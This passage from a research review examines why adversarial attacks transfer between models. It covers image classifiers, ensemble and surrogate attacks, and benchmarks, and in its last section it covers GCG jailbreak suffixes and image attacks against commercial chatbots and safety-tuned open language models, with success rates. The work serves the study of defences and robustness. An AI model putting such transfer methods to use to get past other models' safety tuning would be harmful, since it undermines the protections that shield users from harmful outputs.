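To test whether attacks change predictive features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a different class. They then relabeled the image as that class, so a picture that looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images got about 63% right on ordinary, correctly labeled images, compared with 10% for guessing.

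In that version they picked the new labels at random. In a harder version, they gave every class the label of the next class on the list, so a classifier that learned from the visible content would have been systematically wrong on the test. Accuracy was still about 44%, which means the new classifier must have learned largely from the perturbations.

They linked this to transfer by training five architectures on images altered against a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these perturbations were also fooled most often by attacks prepared on a ResNet-50. This is one of the few vision experiments directly about targets, and it suggests that a target is more vulnerable the more readily it learns the fragile features its surrogate relies on. But the experiment has only five data points, and the architectures also differ in many other respects.

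Nakkiran (2019) replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* with perturbations that fooled one classifier but not others. When he repeated the relabeling experiment with these images, the new classifier learned almost nothing that helped on ordinary ones. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network and have no basis in the data. This counts against the claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, but it is fairly good evidence for the narrower claim about transfer, because the perturbations without useful features were also the ones that didn't transfer.

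Another explanation doesn't rely on predictive patterns. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for these concepts can't all be perpendicular, so a push along one also disturbs others. With three concepts spread evenly over a plane, each pair of directions is 120 degrees apart and has a cosine of −0.5. Moving the activation by 1 toward the first concept moves it by −0.5 along each of the other two. In toy networks, this interference is enough to create adversarial examples, and networks trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, which would let attacks transfer.

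Both explanations predict more transfer between models with overlapping data, so we can't tell from the experiments on overlap which is right. The answer matters for defense. If fragile patterns in the training images are the cause, removing them should help, and Ilyas and colleagues got some robustness to direct attacks by ordinary training on images from which they had removed most of these patterns. If interference is the cause, giving the network more capacity might help more.

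### Slightly robust surrogates

Networks adversarially trained with a small perturbation budget are better surrogates for attacking ordinary targets than ordinarily trained networks are. As the budget grows, this advantage peaks and then declines. The advantage may be surprising, because adversarial training discourages a network from relying on fragile features, and ordinary targets still rely on them.

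Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the rise and fall by two effects that pull in opposite directions. One is smoothness. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst perturbed version of each image, which they split into the loss on the clean image and the extra loss from the perturbation. If the clean image is at a local minimum of the loss, the gradient there is zero, and the extra loss depends on curvature:

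$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\approx\tfrac12\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction (the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives). If $\sigma$ is 50, a training budget of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.25, and a budget of 0.2 adds 1. Training thus flattens the loss surface, and a direction of attack found on a flatter surface stays useful for longer.

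A larger training budget also reduces gradient alignment. When Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities, smoothness improved steeply at small budgets and then leveled off, because there was little curvature left to remove, while alignment with ordinary targets kept declining. Increasing the budget therefore helps an attacker only until the loss of alignment outweighs the gain in smoothness.

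They suspected that alignment falls because attacked images differ from natural ones, so the network is in effect learning from a different dataset. They tested this with four common ways of modifying training data. Mixup blends two images and their labels, and cutmix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels to match. Cutout blanks out a region of the image. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and assigns some of the label's probability to wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, all four reduced alignment with ordinary targets, and the three that change the labels reduced it most.

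The table gives some of the attack success rates. The surrogates are all ResNet18s that differ only in their training, and the targets are all ordinarily trained VGG16s (an older convolutional design). The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps to increase the loss and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

| Surrogate's training | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
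|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| Strong cutmix | 10.8% | 15.7% | 28.6% |
| Strong mixup | 15.5% | 27.6% | 49.1% |
| Strong label smoothing | 28.0% | 46.8% | 66.1% |
| Strong cutout | 26.9% | 53.1% | 79.1% |
| Adversarial training | 50.3% | 82.7% | 95.8% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 55.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 64.3% | 94.1% | 99.7% |

Sharpness-aware minimization, in the last row, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. Zhang and colleagues averaged each figure over surrogates from three random seeds. At a budget of 8/255, the spread was ±3.5 points for ordinary training and ±4.5 for adversarial training, which is wide enough to matter for the closer comparisons.

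Testing a target with a single surrogate can therefore be misleading. At 8/255, the same VGG16 looks fairly safe if the surrogate was trained with strong cutmix and almost defenseless if it was trained with sharpness-aware minimization. Higher accuracy on clean images doesn't make a surrogate better for testing either, since the modifications that produced the most accurate surrogates also led to the weakest attacks.

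Smoothness alone doesn't predict how well a surrogate's attacks transfer. Label smoothing made surrogates smoother, but their attacks transferred less well, presumably because it reduced alignment too much. The gradient penalty produced smoother surrogates than sharpness-aware minimization did, yet on CIFAR-10 sharpness-aware minimization transferred better in 11 of 12 comparisons that counted any error as a success. On ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten categories, the gradient penalty transferred better in 11 of 12. Demontis and colleagues had found that more strongly regularized surrogates transfer better, and this is an exception to that rule.

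Adversarially trained surrogates beat ordinary ones against some targets but not all. At the smallest budget, they raised the success rate against VGG16 from 42.3% to 50.3% but lowered it against another convolutional network, DenseNet121, from 70.7% to 65.3%. The gains could be large on ImageNette, where adversarially training the surrogate raised the success rate against MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, from 49.3% to 97.5% at a budget of 16/255.

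VGG16 was also harder to fool than DenseNet121 with every type of surrogate at 4/255. The attacks may have suited DenseNet121 better because all the surrogates were ResNet18s, and ResNets and DenseNets both have connections that skip over layers, while VGG16 has none. Testing surrogates built like VGG16 would help show whether the difference comes from this similarity or from the target itself.

Because cosine similarity is symmetric, ordinary surrogates should align poorly with a target trained with cutmix or mixup. Zhang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when the targets' training data are modified. But they hypothesize that alignment depends on how much the two models' training data differ, so an attacker who guessed the modification and applied it to the surrogate's training data could expect to recover some of the lost alignment. The protection would therefore depend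 on both models, much like the protection from low learning rates in Zimmer and Karame's experiments.

Pretraining may limit this protection further. Cutout slightly reduced alignment on CIFAR-10, where Zhang and colleagues trained the networks from scratch. It had hardly any effect on ImageNette, where they started from networks already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection that includes the ImageNette categories. They suggest that blanking out parts of an image doesn't erase what a network has already learned. If a company fine-tunes a public model on unusual data, the resulting model might therefore still be closely aligned with the public one.

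### Gradient masking and ensemble adversarial training

Adversarial training should lower the target's sensitivity, but training on one-step attacks can produce gradient masking instead. These attacks use the network's current gradient, so training can reduce the loss on them either by making the network robust or by making its gradient less useful for finding its weaknesses.

An invented example with a single direction of attack shows how it works. Let $t$ be the distance moved from the original image, and suppose the target's loss is

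$$\ell(t) = -0.4 - t + 100\,t^3,$$

with a negative loss meaning a correct answer, as before. The budget lets the attacker move up to 0.2 either way. At the original image the slope is −1, so a one-step direct attack moves in the negative direction. It reaches $t=-0.2$, where the loss is −1.0, and the classifier is further from an error than it was at the start. Smaller steps barely help. They climb to a local peak at about $t=-0.058$, where the loss is −0.36, and stop.

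If a surrogate lacks this dip in its loss and its gradient points in the positive direction, its attack moves the input to $t=0.2$, where the target's loss is 0.2 and the target makes an error. An attacker with access to the target's weights could also find this weak spot by starting from a random point nearby, because beyond $t=0.058$ the slope is positive and the gradient points toward $t=0.2$.

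In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) found this behavior in networks trained on one-step attacks, including large ImageNet classifiers, and used a random first step to expose it. Their remedy was to compute some of the training attacks on other networks whose weights stay fixed. Distorting the new network's gradient does not weaken these attacks, so training can reduce the loss on them only by making the network withstand them.

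The resulting ImageNet classifiers resisted one-step attacks transferred from networks outside the training ensemble better than classifiers trained only on their own attacks did. One of them won the first round of a 2017 competition for defenses. The method gave much less protection against direct attacks with many steps, and researchers soon found stronger transferred attacks that substantially reduced the classifiers' accuracy. Training on attacks from a few other models may not protect against an attacker whose surrogate differs from those models.

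*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) describes adversarial training against multi-step attacks as the most reliable defense to have emerged since, though the paper's results complicate that judgment.

### Adversarially trained targets against newer attacks

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained a version of each of 36 architectures, both convolutional networks and vision transformers (which split an image into patches and relate every patch to every other). For the main comparison, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, using a method that averages the surrogate's gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. This averaging helps attacks transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.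 The table gives the targets' average accuracy, which is lower when attacks transfer better.

| | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogates | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 26.58% | 13.16% |

Adversarial training raised the targets' accuracy by about 15 percentage points against attacks crafted on ordinary surrogates, but lowered it by about 13 points against attacks crafted on adversarially trained surrogates. A company that tested its model only with ordinary surrogates would conclude that the defense works, but an attacker using an adversarially trained surrogate would find the defended model easier to fool than an undefended one.

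Adversarially trained networks usually do somewhat worse on clean images, so comparisons across a row of the table are hard to interpret. Comparisons within a column avoid this problem because the targets are the same. Switching to adversarially trained surrogates lowered the ordinary targets' accuracy by 6 points and the adversarially trained targets' accuracy by 35. If these surrogates were simply better at producing attacks, the two drops should have been closer, so most of the damage to the adversarially trained targets seems to depend on the pairing of surrogate and target.

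The effect appeared across architectures. When surrogate and target were both adversarially trained, the target's accuracy fell to 9.02% if both were convolutional networks and 11.95% if both were transformers. Adversarially trained surrogates also did more damage than ordinary ones when attacks crossed from one family to the other. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads different networks to learn similar robust features, and so to share weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that adversarially trained classifiers overlap in the image regions they are sensitive to, which fits this explanation. So does the close gradient alignment that Zhang and colleagues measured between adversarially trained networks and networks trained with a penalty on input gradients. If this simpler penalty aligns the gradients nearly as well, an attacker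 may not need to reproduce the target's adversarial training.

The two groups of networks differ in more than one respect, however. Awad and colleagues downloaded the ordinary networks already trained, but trained all the robust ones themselves with the same procedure. Some of the transfer between the robust networks may therefore come from that shared procedure rather than from their shared type of defense. Testing robust networks that several laboratories had trained independently would show how much. The perturbation budget is also large, and adversarially trained surrogates might have a smaller advantage in attacks that change the image less.

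If most companies adopted the same form of adversarial training, each would be making its model a better surrogate for attacks on the others.

### From small classifiers to language models

Controlled experiments are practical for image classifiers because these models are cheap to train. Researchers can train dozens, changing one setting at a time and repeating the procedure with new random seeds, which lets them identify causes. Most researchers cannot afford to pretrain a large language model several times to vary its data or architecture.

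It is uncertain how far these causes carry over to large language models. Vu and colleagues extended their experiments on overlap from small classifiers to these models. Sharing data and tasks clearly went with more similar representations in models that classify images or text, but the trend was weaker in models that generate text. They tested attack transfer only on vision models. A jailbreak also has to overcome the tendency to refuse that developers add after pretraining, which ordinary image classifiers lack. Two language models with nearly the same pretraining data could therefore still respond very differently to the same attack.

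## Surveys of many image models, and attacks built on several surrogates at once

In a survey, researchers craft attacks on each of a set of existing models and test them on the others. This can cover far more architectures than most researchers could train themselves, but any two of the models usually differ in several ways at once.

### Architecture families

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers. To limit other differences, they chose models with accuracies between 79% and 83% and left out any that had extra training data or had learned by imitating another model. They prepared PGD attacks on 5,000 images with a budget of 8/255 and scored each pair of models by how often the attacks transferred:

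$$\mathrm{SAT}(A,B)=\ln\left(100\cdot\frac{r_{A\to B}+r_{B\to A}}{2}\right).$$

Here $r_{A\to B}$ is the share of images altered to fool $A$ that also fool $B$, counting only images that both models classify correctly before alteration. The maximum score is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. The average score over all pairs was 2.73, which corresponds to a success rate of about 15%.

They then sorted the models into ten clusters, a number they chose. Many clusters match familiar designs. One consists of twelve convolutional networks, mostly ResNets and their variants. But some clusters contain both convolutional networks and transformers. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, is in the same cluster as the transformer Swin. Both begin by cutting the image into 4×4 patches, and they use the same kind of normalization and the same activation function. A vision transformer that reads 32×32 patches was grouped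 with convolutional networks, apart from a similar one that reads 16×16 patches.

To find out which design choices matter, Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 components and fitted a regression that predicts a pair's score from the components on which the two models differ. The basic type of architecture contributed most. The design of the first layers contributed about as much as normalization, activation function or attention, and the use of depthwise convolution (a cheaper kind of filter) contributed little. But the components tend to occur together, so a regression can't reliably separate their effects. For example, all ten models classed as transformers use layer normalization and the GELU activation, and ConvNeXt is the only convolutional network that combines the two.

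They also measured how much transfer changes when the architecture stays the same and only the training differs. The table gives the average scores, with the equivalent success rates in brackets.

| What differs between the models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S (a small vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Learning rate and similar settings | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
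| The whole training method | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture as well (all 69 models) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than training. The figures don't clearly support this, because the 69 models also differ in how their developers trained them. For ResNet-50, changing the training method lowers the score by 0.96 from its level for random restarts, and changing the architecture as well lowers it by only another 0.54. But the training methods in this test varied unusually widely, and some used vast amounts of extra data, so the comparison doesn't show that training matters more, either.

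The score also averages the success rates in the two directions, so a pair with rates of 5% and 45% scores the same as a pair with 25% both ways, even though one model in the first pair may be much harder to attack.

### Similar representations

Hwang and colleagues define similarity by transfer, so they cannot use it to explain transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, measured the two separately, comparing CKA between 20 convolutional networks with the success of 14 transferred attacks.

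The relationship between CKA and attack success was weak and inconsistent. The two were somewhat correlated for attacks prepared on AlexNet, the VGG networks and the DenseNets, but not for those prepared on ResNets and RegNets. No attack had a consistent correlation across surrogates. The strongest correlations were for AlexNet, where success rates differed by only about 7 percentage points. Transfer between the two most similar networks, SqueezeNet and MNASNet (CKA of 0.57), was among the lowest.

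The data may have been too uniform to reveal much. CKA ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, and eight of the 14 attacks transferred more than 90% of the time on average. Those rates exceed the 87% average for attacks on the networks' own surrogates, which is odd and suggests that the success rates partly reflect something other than transfer. But Vu, Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer better between vision models with similar representations, so the evidence on CKA is mixed.

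Klause and Bunzel had more success with a decision tree that predicted transfer from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. For targeted attacks that don't use gradients, 96% of its predictions were within one percentage point of the actual success rate. For attacks that use gradients, it generally did worse than guessing the average. The good predictions may have had little to do with similarity. A network's layer count nearly identifies it, and the same targets appeared in the training and test data, so the tree could have learned each target's usual success rate. The choice of surrogate made little difference to these gradient-free attacks anyway.

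The choice of target, by contrast, had a consistent effect. The average success rate ranged from 68% against SqueezeNet to 87% against the largest RegNet. Larger networks were generally easier to fool, and smaller ones generally made better surrogates. This agrees with what Demontis and colleagues found for simpler classifiers.

### Backbone, pretraining and training data

Surveys of downloaded models cannot show which property of a model causes its resistance, because architecture, data and training recipe vary together. For instance, developers often train vision transformers with heavy data augmentation, and Zhang and colleagues showed that mixup and cutmix reduce gradient alignment even when the architecture stays the same. Poor transfer between a ResNet and a transformer could therefore come from the augmentation, the architecture or both. Hwang and colleagues' survey also cannot show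 the effect of training data, since all 69 models were trained on ImageNet.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, from September 2026, avoids much of this problem by using every combination of three properties. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira trained 60 detectors of faked face images, covering six backbones (underlying architectures, three convolutional and three transformer), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five training sets. Four sets each contained one type of fake, such as swapped faces, and the fifth contained all four types. The attacks altered 2,000 fakes, with a budget of 8/255, so that a detector would accept them as real.

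They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT, which looks for a perturbation that still works after slight rotation, shifting, rescaling and added noise. To isolate the effect of each property, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, holding the other properties fixed. The table shows how many percentage points sharing each property added to the success rate, with 95% confidence intervals.

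| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Same training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Same family (convolutional or transformer), different backbone | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

An unusual backbone would thus help a company most against AutoAttack, while unusual pretraining and training data would help most against CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same backbone are sensitive to similar small changes, while detectors with the same data rely on similar cues in the image. They did not measure gradients or representations to test this.

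Hwang and colleagues had found that the choice of attack hardly mattered. Across eight of their models, scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a correlation of 0.98. This is compatible with the detector result, because training data was the factor whose effect depended most on the attack among the detectors, and it did not vary in the earlier survey.

The effect of pretraining doesn't come mainly from shared starting weights. Of the 870 matched comparisons used to measure it, 750 involve detectors with different backbones, which cannot start from the same weights. These detectors must have learned something similar from the same pretraining data or task. Some of the effect could also come from fine-tuning settings, which differed between the two kinds of pretraining.

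Mamede and colleagues trained each detector only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies between random seeds. They included no adversarially trained or otherwise defended detectors. Many of the detectors were also poor at recognizing types of fakes they weren't trained on, and better detectors might share different weaknesses.

Attacks built on a single surrogate usually failed against these targets, with average success rates of 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. But when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if any available attack on it worked, the rate rose to 96.4%. It was still 64.5% when they excluded surrogates that had the target's backbone or all of its training data. To reach 64.5%, an attacker would need up to 80 attempts per image and a way to tell which one had worked.

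### How ensemble attacks work

An ensemble attack combines the surrogates before the attacker tries anything on the target. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, introduced the method on the hypothesis that an image that fools several models will probably fool another. To make models assign the label $y^*$ to an image, the attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

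$$-\log\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_i(y^*\mid x')\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives to the label and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1.

They tested this on 100 images and five ImageNet classifiers, holding out one classifier as the target and using the other four as surrogates. The table compares the results with those from single surrogates. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target predicts any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the target predicts $y^*$.

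| Target | Untargeted, one surrogate | Untargeted, four surrogates | Targeted, one surrogate | Targeted, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

The untargeted ensemble attacks did better even though they changed the images less. The targeted ones changed the images more, but larger changes had not helped targeted attacks built on a single surrogate. The targeted ensemble attacks worked best on the three ResNets, perhaps because two of the four surrogates used against each ResNet were also ResNets.

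Yanpei Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients of the five models were almost perpendicular to one another at the original images, but that their decision boundaries lay close together, which partly explains why attacks still transferred.

Averaging helps because the surrogates' idiosyncrasies partly cancel out. Suppose that each model's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that all the models share and a private part of length 2, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. Each gradient then has length $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}=\sqrt5$. When an attacker averages $n$ surrogates, the shared part keeps its length, but the private parts combine to a length of only $2/\sqrt n$. The cosine between this average and the target's gradient is

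$$\cos\theta_n=\frac{1}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt{1+4/n}}.$$

The table shows how this changes with the number of surrogates. The last column is for surrogates that resemble one another but not the target. Most of each surrogate's private part (a component of length $\sqrt3$) is then common to all of them and does not cancel.

| Surrogates | Cosine, unrelated surrogates | Budget needed, relative to a direct attack | Cosine, related surrogates |
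|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.22 |

Even with unlimited surrogates, the cosine never exceeds $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, because the surrogates contain no information about the target's private part. If that part had length 5 instead of 2, the ceiling would be about 0.20. A target with a large private part therefore remains somewhat more resistant to transferred attacks than to direct ones, however many surrogates the attacker uses.

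The model resists ensemble attacks only relative to direct attacks. As the number of surrogates grows, the rise in the target's loss approaches $\epsilon$ times the length of the shared part, regardless of the length of the private part. Adding idiosyncrasies to a model therefore strengthens direct attacks but does not weaken ensemble attacks. To resist ensembles, the model must become less sensitive to the directions it shares with other models.

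Theory also supports using unrelated surrogates. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives an upper bound on how far an ensemble attack falls short of the best possible transferable attack. The bound tightens when there are more surrogates and when they are less dependent on each other. Part of the analysis assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same population of accurate models, which may not hold for a target trained in an unusual way.

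### Dozens of surrogates

Another group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of surrogates to 64. They made targeted attacks on 100 images with a budget of 8/255 and tested them on seven classifiers with architectures absent from the ensemble. The success rate followed

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha\log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target, the label and the attack. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of percentage points.

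A steady gain in success rate up to 64 surrogates is consistent with the ceiling on alignment in the illustration, where most of the improvement comes early. The success rate also depends on how many images are close to the target's decision boundary, and a small gain in alignment can push many of them across. The logarithmic trend must end somewhere, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

Simple averaging worked less well with so many models. Chuan Liu and colleagues found that the surrogates' gradients increasingly canceled out, until their average was close to zero and the attack made little progress. We would expect this from the illustration if the shared part were very small. Methods that look for directions that the surrogates' gradients share avoided the problem.

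More surrogates also helped against defended targets. Chuan Liu and colleagues report improvements of more than 20% against adversarially trained models and more than 30% against DiffPure, which uses an image generator to clean each image before classification. They conclude that larger ensembles can break adversarial training, but their two adversarially trained targets were trained with older, weaker methods that use one-step attacks.

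They also attacked commercial chatbots from 2024. Their surrogates were 12 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. With a budget of 16/255, the attacker's chosen object appeared in 52% to 99% of GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered images, depending on the object, and in 42% to 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These attacks changed what the chatbots reported seeing, which may be easier than changing whether they refuse a request. Adding surrogates did not help in an experiment with image jailbreaks, which a later section describes.

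### Current transfer rates

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large benchmark. It reviews more than a hundred attacks and tests many of them under the same conditions, with 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates for MI-FGSM, a standard attack that smooths its steps by carrying over part of the previous ones, when crafted on one surrogate (ResNet-50) and on four convolutional networks. The last column is for OPS, the most successful untargeted attack tested from a single ResNet-50. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while computing the gradient.

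| Target | MI-FGSM, one surrogate | MI-FGSM, four surrogates | OPS, one surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 14.5% | 32.2% | 90.6% |
| PiT (transformer) | 22.5% | 52.6% | 95.3% |
| Swin (transformer) | 28.1% | 65.3% | 96.3% |
| Adversarially trained network | 40.6% | 43.4% | 60.9% |
| Randomized smoothing (a vote over noisy copies) | 27.4% | 31.4% | 69.4% |
| DiffPure | 13.3% | 20.6% | 88.9% |

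A target that withstands one transferred attack may therefore fail badly against another from the same surrogate. ViT looks fairly safe against MI-FGSM, even with four surrogates, but OPS succeeds on nine images in ten. Random variation can evidently partly replace extra surrogates, perhaps by averaging out some of ResNet-50's peculiarities.

The adversarially trained network probably only appears more vulnerable to MI-FGSM than the transformers because Wang and colleagues count every error as a success, including errors on images that the target would have misclassified anyway. Even the weakest untargeted attacks score about 38% to 40% against this network, so ordinary mistakes probably account for most of that figure. If so, adversarial training still gave the most protection against OPS. Ordinary mistakes rarely produce the label chosen in a targeted attack, and most targeted methods succeeded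 less than 1% of the time against this network, although OPS reached 45.2%.

The benchmark also helps separate how easily a target is fooled in general from how well attacks transfer between a particular pair of models. VGG-16 seems to be an easier target than PiT whichever family the surrogate comes from. MI-FGSM attacks from ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 57.9% of the time and PiT only 22.5%. That gap alone could reflect poor transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but all ten attacks that Wang and colleagues tested from vision transformers also fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled PiT. Part of the difference may be that VGG-16 makes more ordinary mistakes.

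Wang and colleagues found several flaws in how earlier papers compared attacks. Some papers proposed new methods without testing them against the best existing ones. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, for example, appeared after VMI-FGSM, but their average success rates are 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. Other papers compared input-transformation attacks only with weaker kinds of attack, or ignored the extra computation a new method needs. A widely used library has also replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones under the same model names, which can distort comparisons by changing the targets. Some researchers also test altered images without first saving them as ordinary image files, although saving rounds the pixel values and can remove part of the perturbation.

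The benchmark's results give little support to Wang and colleagues' claim that ensemble attacks with adaptive weights or adjusted gradients outperform simple averaging. Only one of the four methods they cite did so, averaging 67.1% against 66.8%. Another, CWA, averaged 59.7%, although Chuan Liu and colleagues had found that it works better than simple averaging in large ensembles. CWA's advantage may appear only with many more than four surrogates.

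## Comparisons of safety-tuning methods in language models

Most comparisons of safety tuning use chatbots that developers have already released. As in the surveys of image classifiers, a difference in resistance could therefore come from the tuning or from any other way the models differ.

### Commercial chatbots in 2023

GCG became well known for the results that *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* reported for commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, open models trained on conversations with ChatGPT, and in one run added two open models from the Guanaco family. They used 25 harmful requests to optimize each suffix and 388 others to test it.

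| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Suffix from the Vicunas (better of two) | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from the Vicunas and Guanacos | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row counts a request as a success if any suffix worked on it, including one made by joining the other three. For PaLM-2, the researchers also drew eight responses to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. Its 66.0% is therefore based on up to 32 responses per request, while the other models gave one response per suffix.

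Zou and colleagues suggested that the attacks worked well against GPT-3.5 because Vicuna was trained on its responses and was in a sense a copy of it. Their figures support this only weakly. The Vicuna suffixes raised the success rate by 32.5 points for GPT-3.5, but also by 26.5 points for GPT-4 and 31.7 for Google's PaLM-2 (with eight tries). The researchers proposed testing the idea by training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one comparison, suffixes from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs transferred best, but that result is an average over several commercial models. It doesn't show whether the advantage was greatest against Claude, as it should be if imitation creates a shared weakness.

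Claude 1 looked resistant until the attack suffixes were also optimized on Guanaco, which suggests that resistance depends on the pairing of the target with the surrogates, the models used to craft the attack. Claude 2 resisted every suffix, but its chat interface seemed to screen prompts before the model received them, so the filter may explain some of that resistance. Transfer improved during the first half of the 500 optimization steps and then declined as the suffix became too specialized to its surrogates.

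*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported that suffixes optimized on Vicuna-7B were much less successful on other models.

### Preference-optimized and imitation-tuned models

Meade and colleagues tested 13 open models with three sets of surrogates from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. They optimized three suffixes on each set and measured how much the suffixes increased harmful responses to the same 25 requests. Six of the 13 models had gone through preference optimization for safety, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families.

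In the April 2024 version of the paper, the mean rise was zero for three of the six preference-optimized models (Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta), and transfer to the other three was also poor. By contrast, suffixes from the two Vicuna-only sets had some success against Guanaco-7B, and suffixes from two of the three sets had some success against MPT-7B-Chat. Even a rise of 20 points is substantial here, because most suffixes achieved 50 points or less on the model they were optimized for.

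Suffixes optimized on the preference-optimized models didn't transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. This is weaker evidence, because many of these attacks had already failed on their surrogates. Two of the three suffixes optimized jointly on both Llama 2 models drew no harmful responses from either, so their failure elsewhere isn't evidence that other models are resistant.

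Meade and colleagues used 21 sets of surrogates. Attacks crafted on even the most successful set barely transferred to Llama2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta, while transfer to some models tuned only by supervised fine-tuning was high. Most of those models reliably refused harmful requests when not under attack, judging by averages over five sets of requests.

| Model | Safety tuning | Harmful responses with no attack |
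|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | Preference optimization | 0.0% |
| Starling-7B-beta | Preference optimization | 1.0% |
| DistilLlama2-7B | Imitation of Llama2-7B-Chat | 0.2% |
| Saferpaca-7B | General instructions plus 2,000 safety examples | 2.1% |
| SelfAlign-7B | Examples that a base model wrote from a short list of principles | 4.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Imitation of ChatGPT | 12.0% |
| Koala-7B | Imitation of larger chat models | 20.4% |

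Meade and colleagues used DistilLlama2-7B to test whether a model trained to imitate another model's refusals also acquires its resistance to attack. They took the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat tuning, and fine-tuned it on user requests paired with Llama2-7B-Chat's responses. The resulting model refused about as reliably as Llama2-7B-Chat. Under direct attack, however, its rate of harmful responses rose sharply within the first few optimization steps, as did the rates for Vicuna, Saferpaca and SelfAlign. Attacks on Llama2-7B-Chat took longer and succeeded less often.

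This comparison is the closest the study comes to a controlled experiment, because the two models share an architecture and pretraining. It shows that a model can learn when to refuse without becoming hard to attack, but the result is clear only for direct attacks. Meade and colleagues single out Koala and Saferpaca for high transfer.

When a suffix worked on a fine-tuned model, it usually also worked on requests that weren't used to find it. On the four such models that Meade and colleagues examined most closely, the suffixes had a larger effect on 25 new requests from the same collection than on the original 25. The suffixes also worked on requests about other subjects, such as hate speech and tax fraud.

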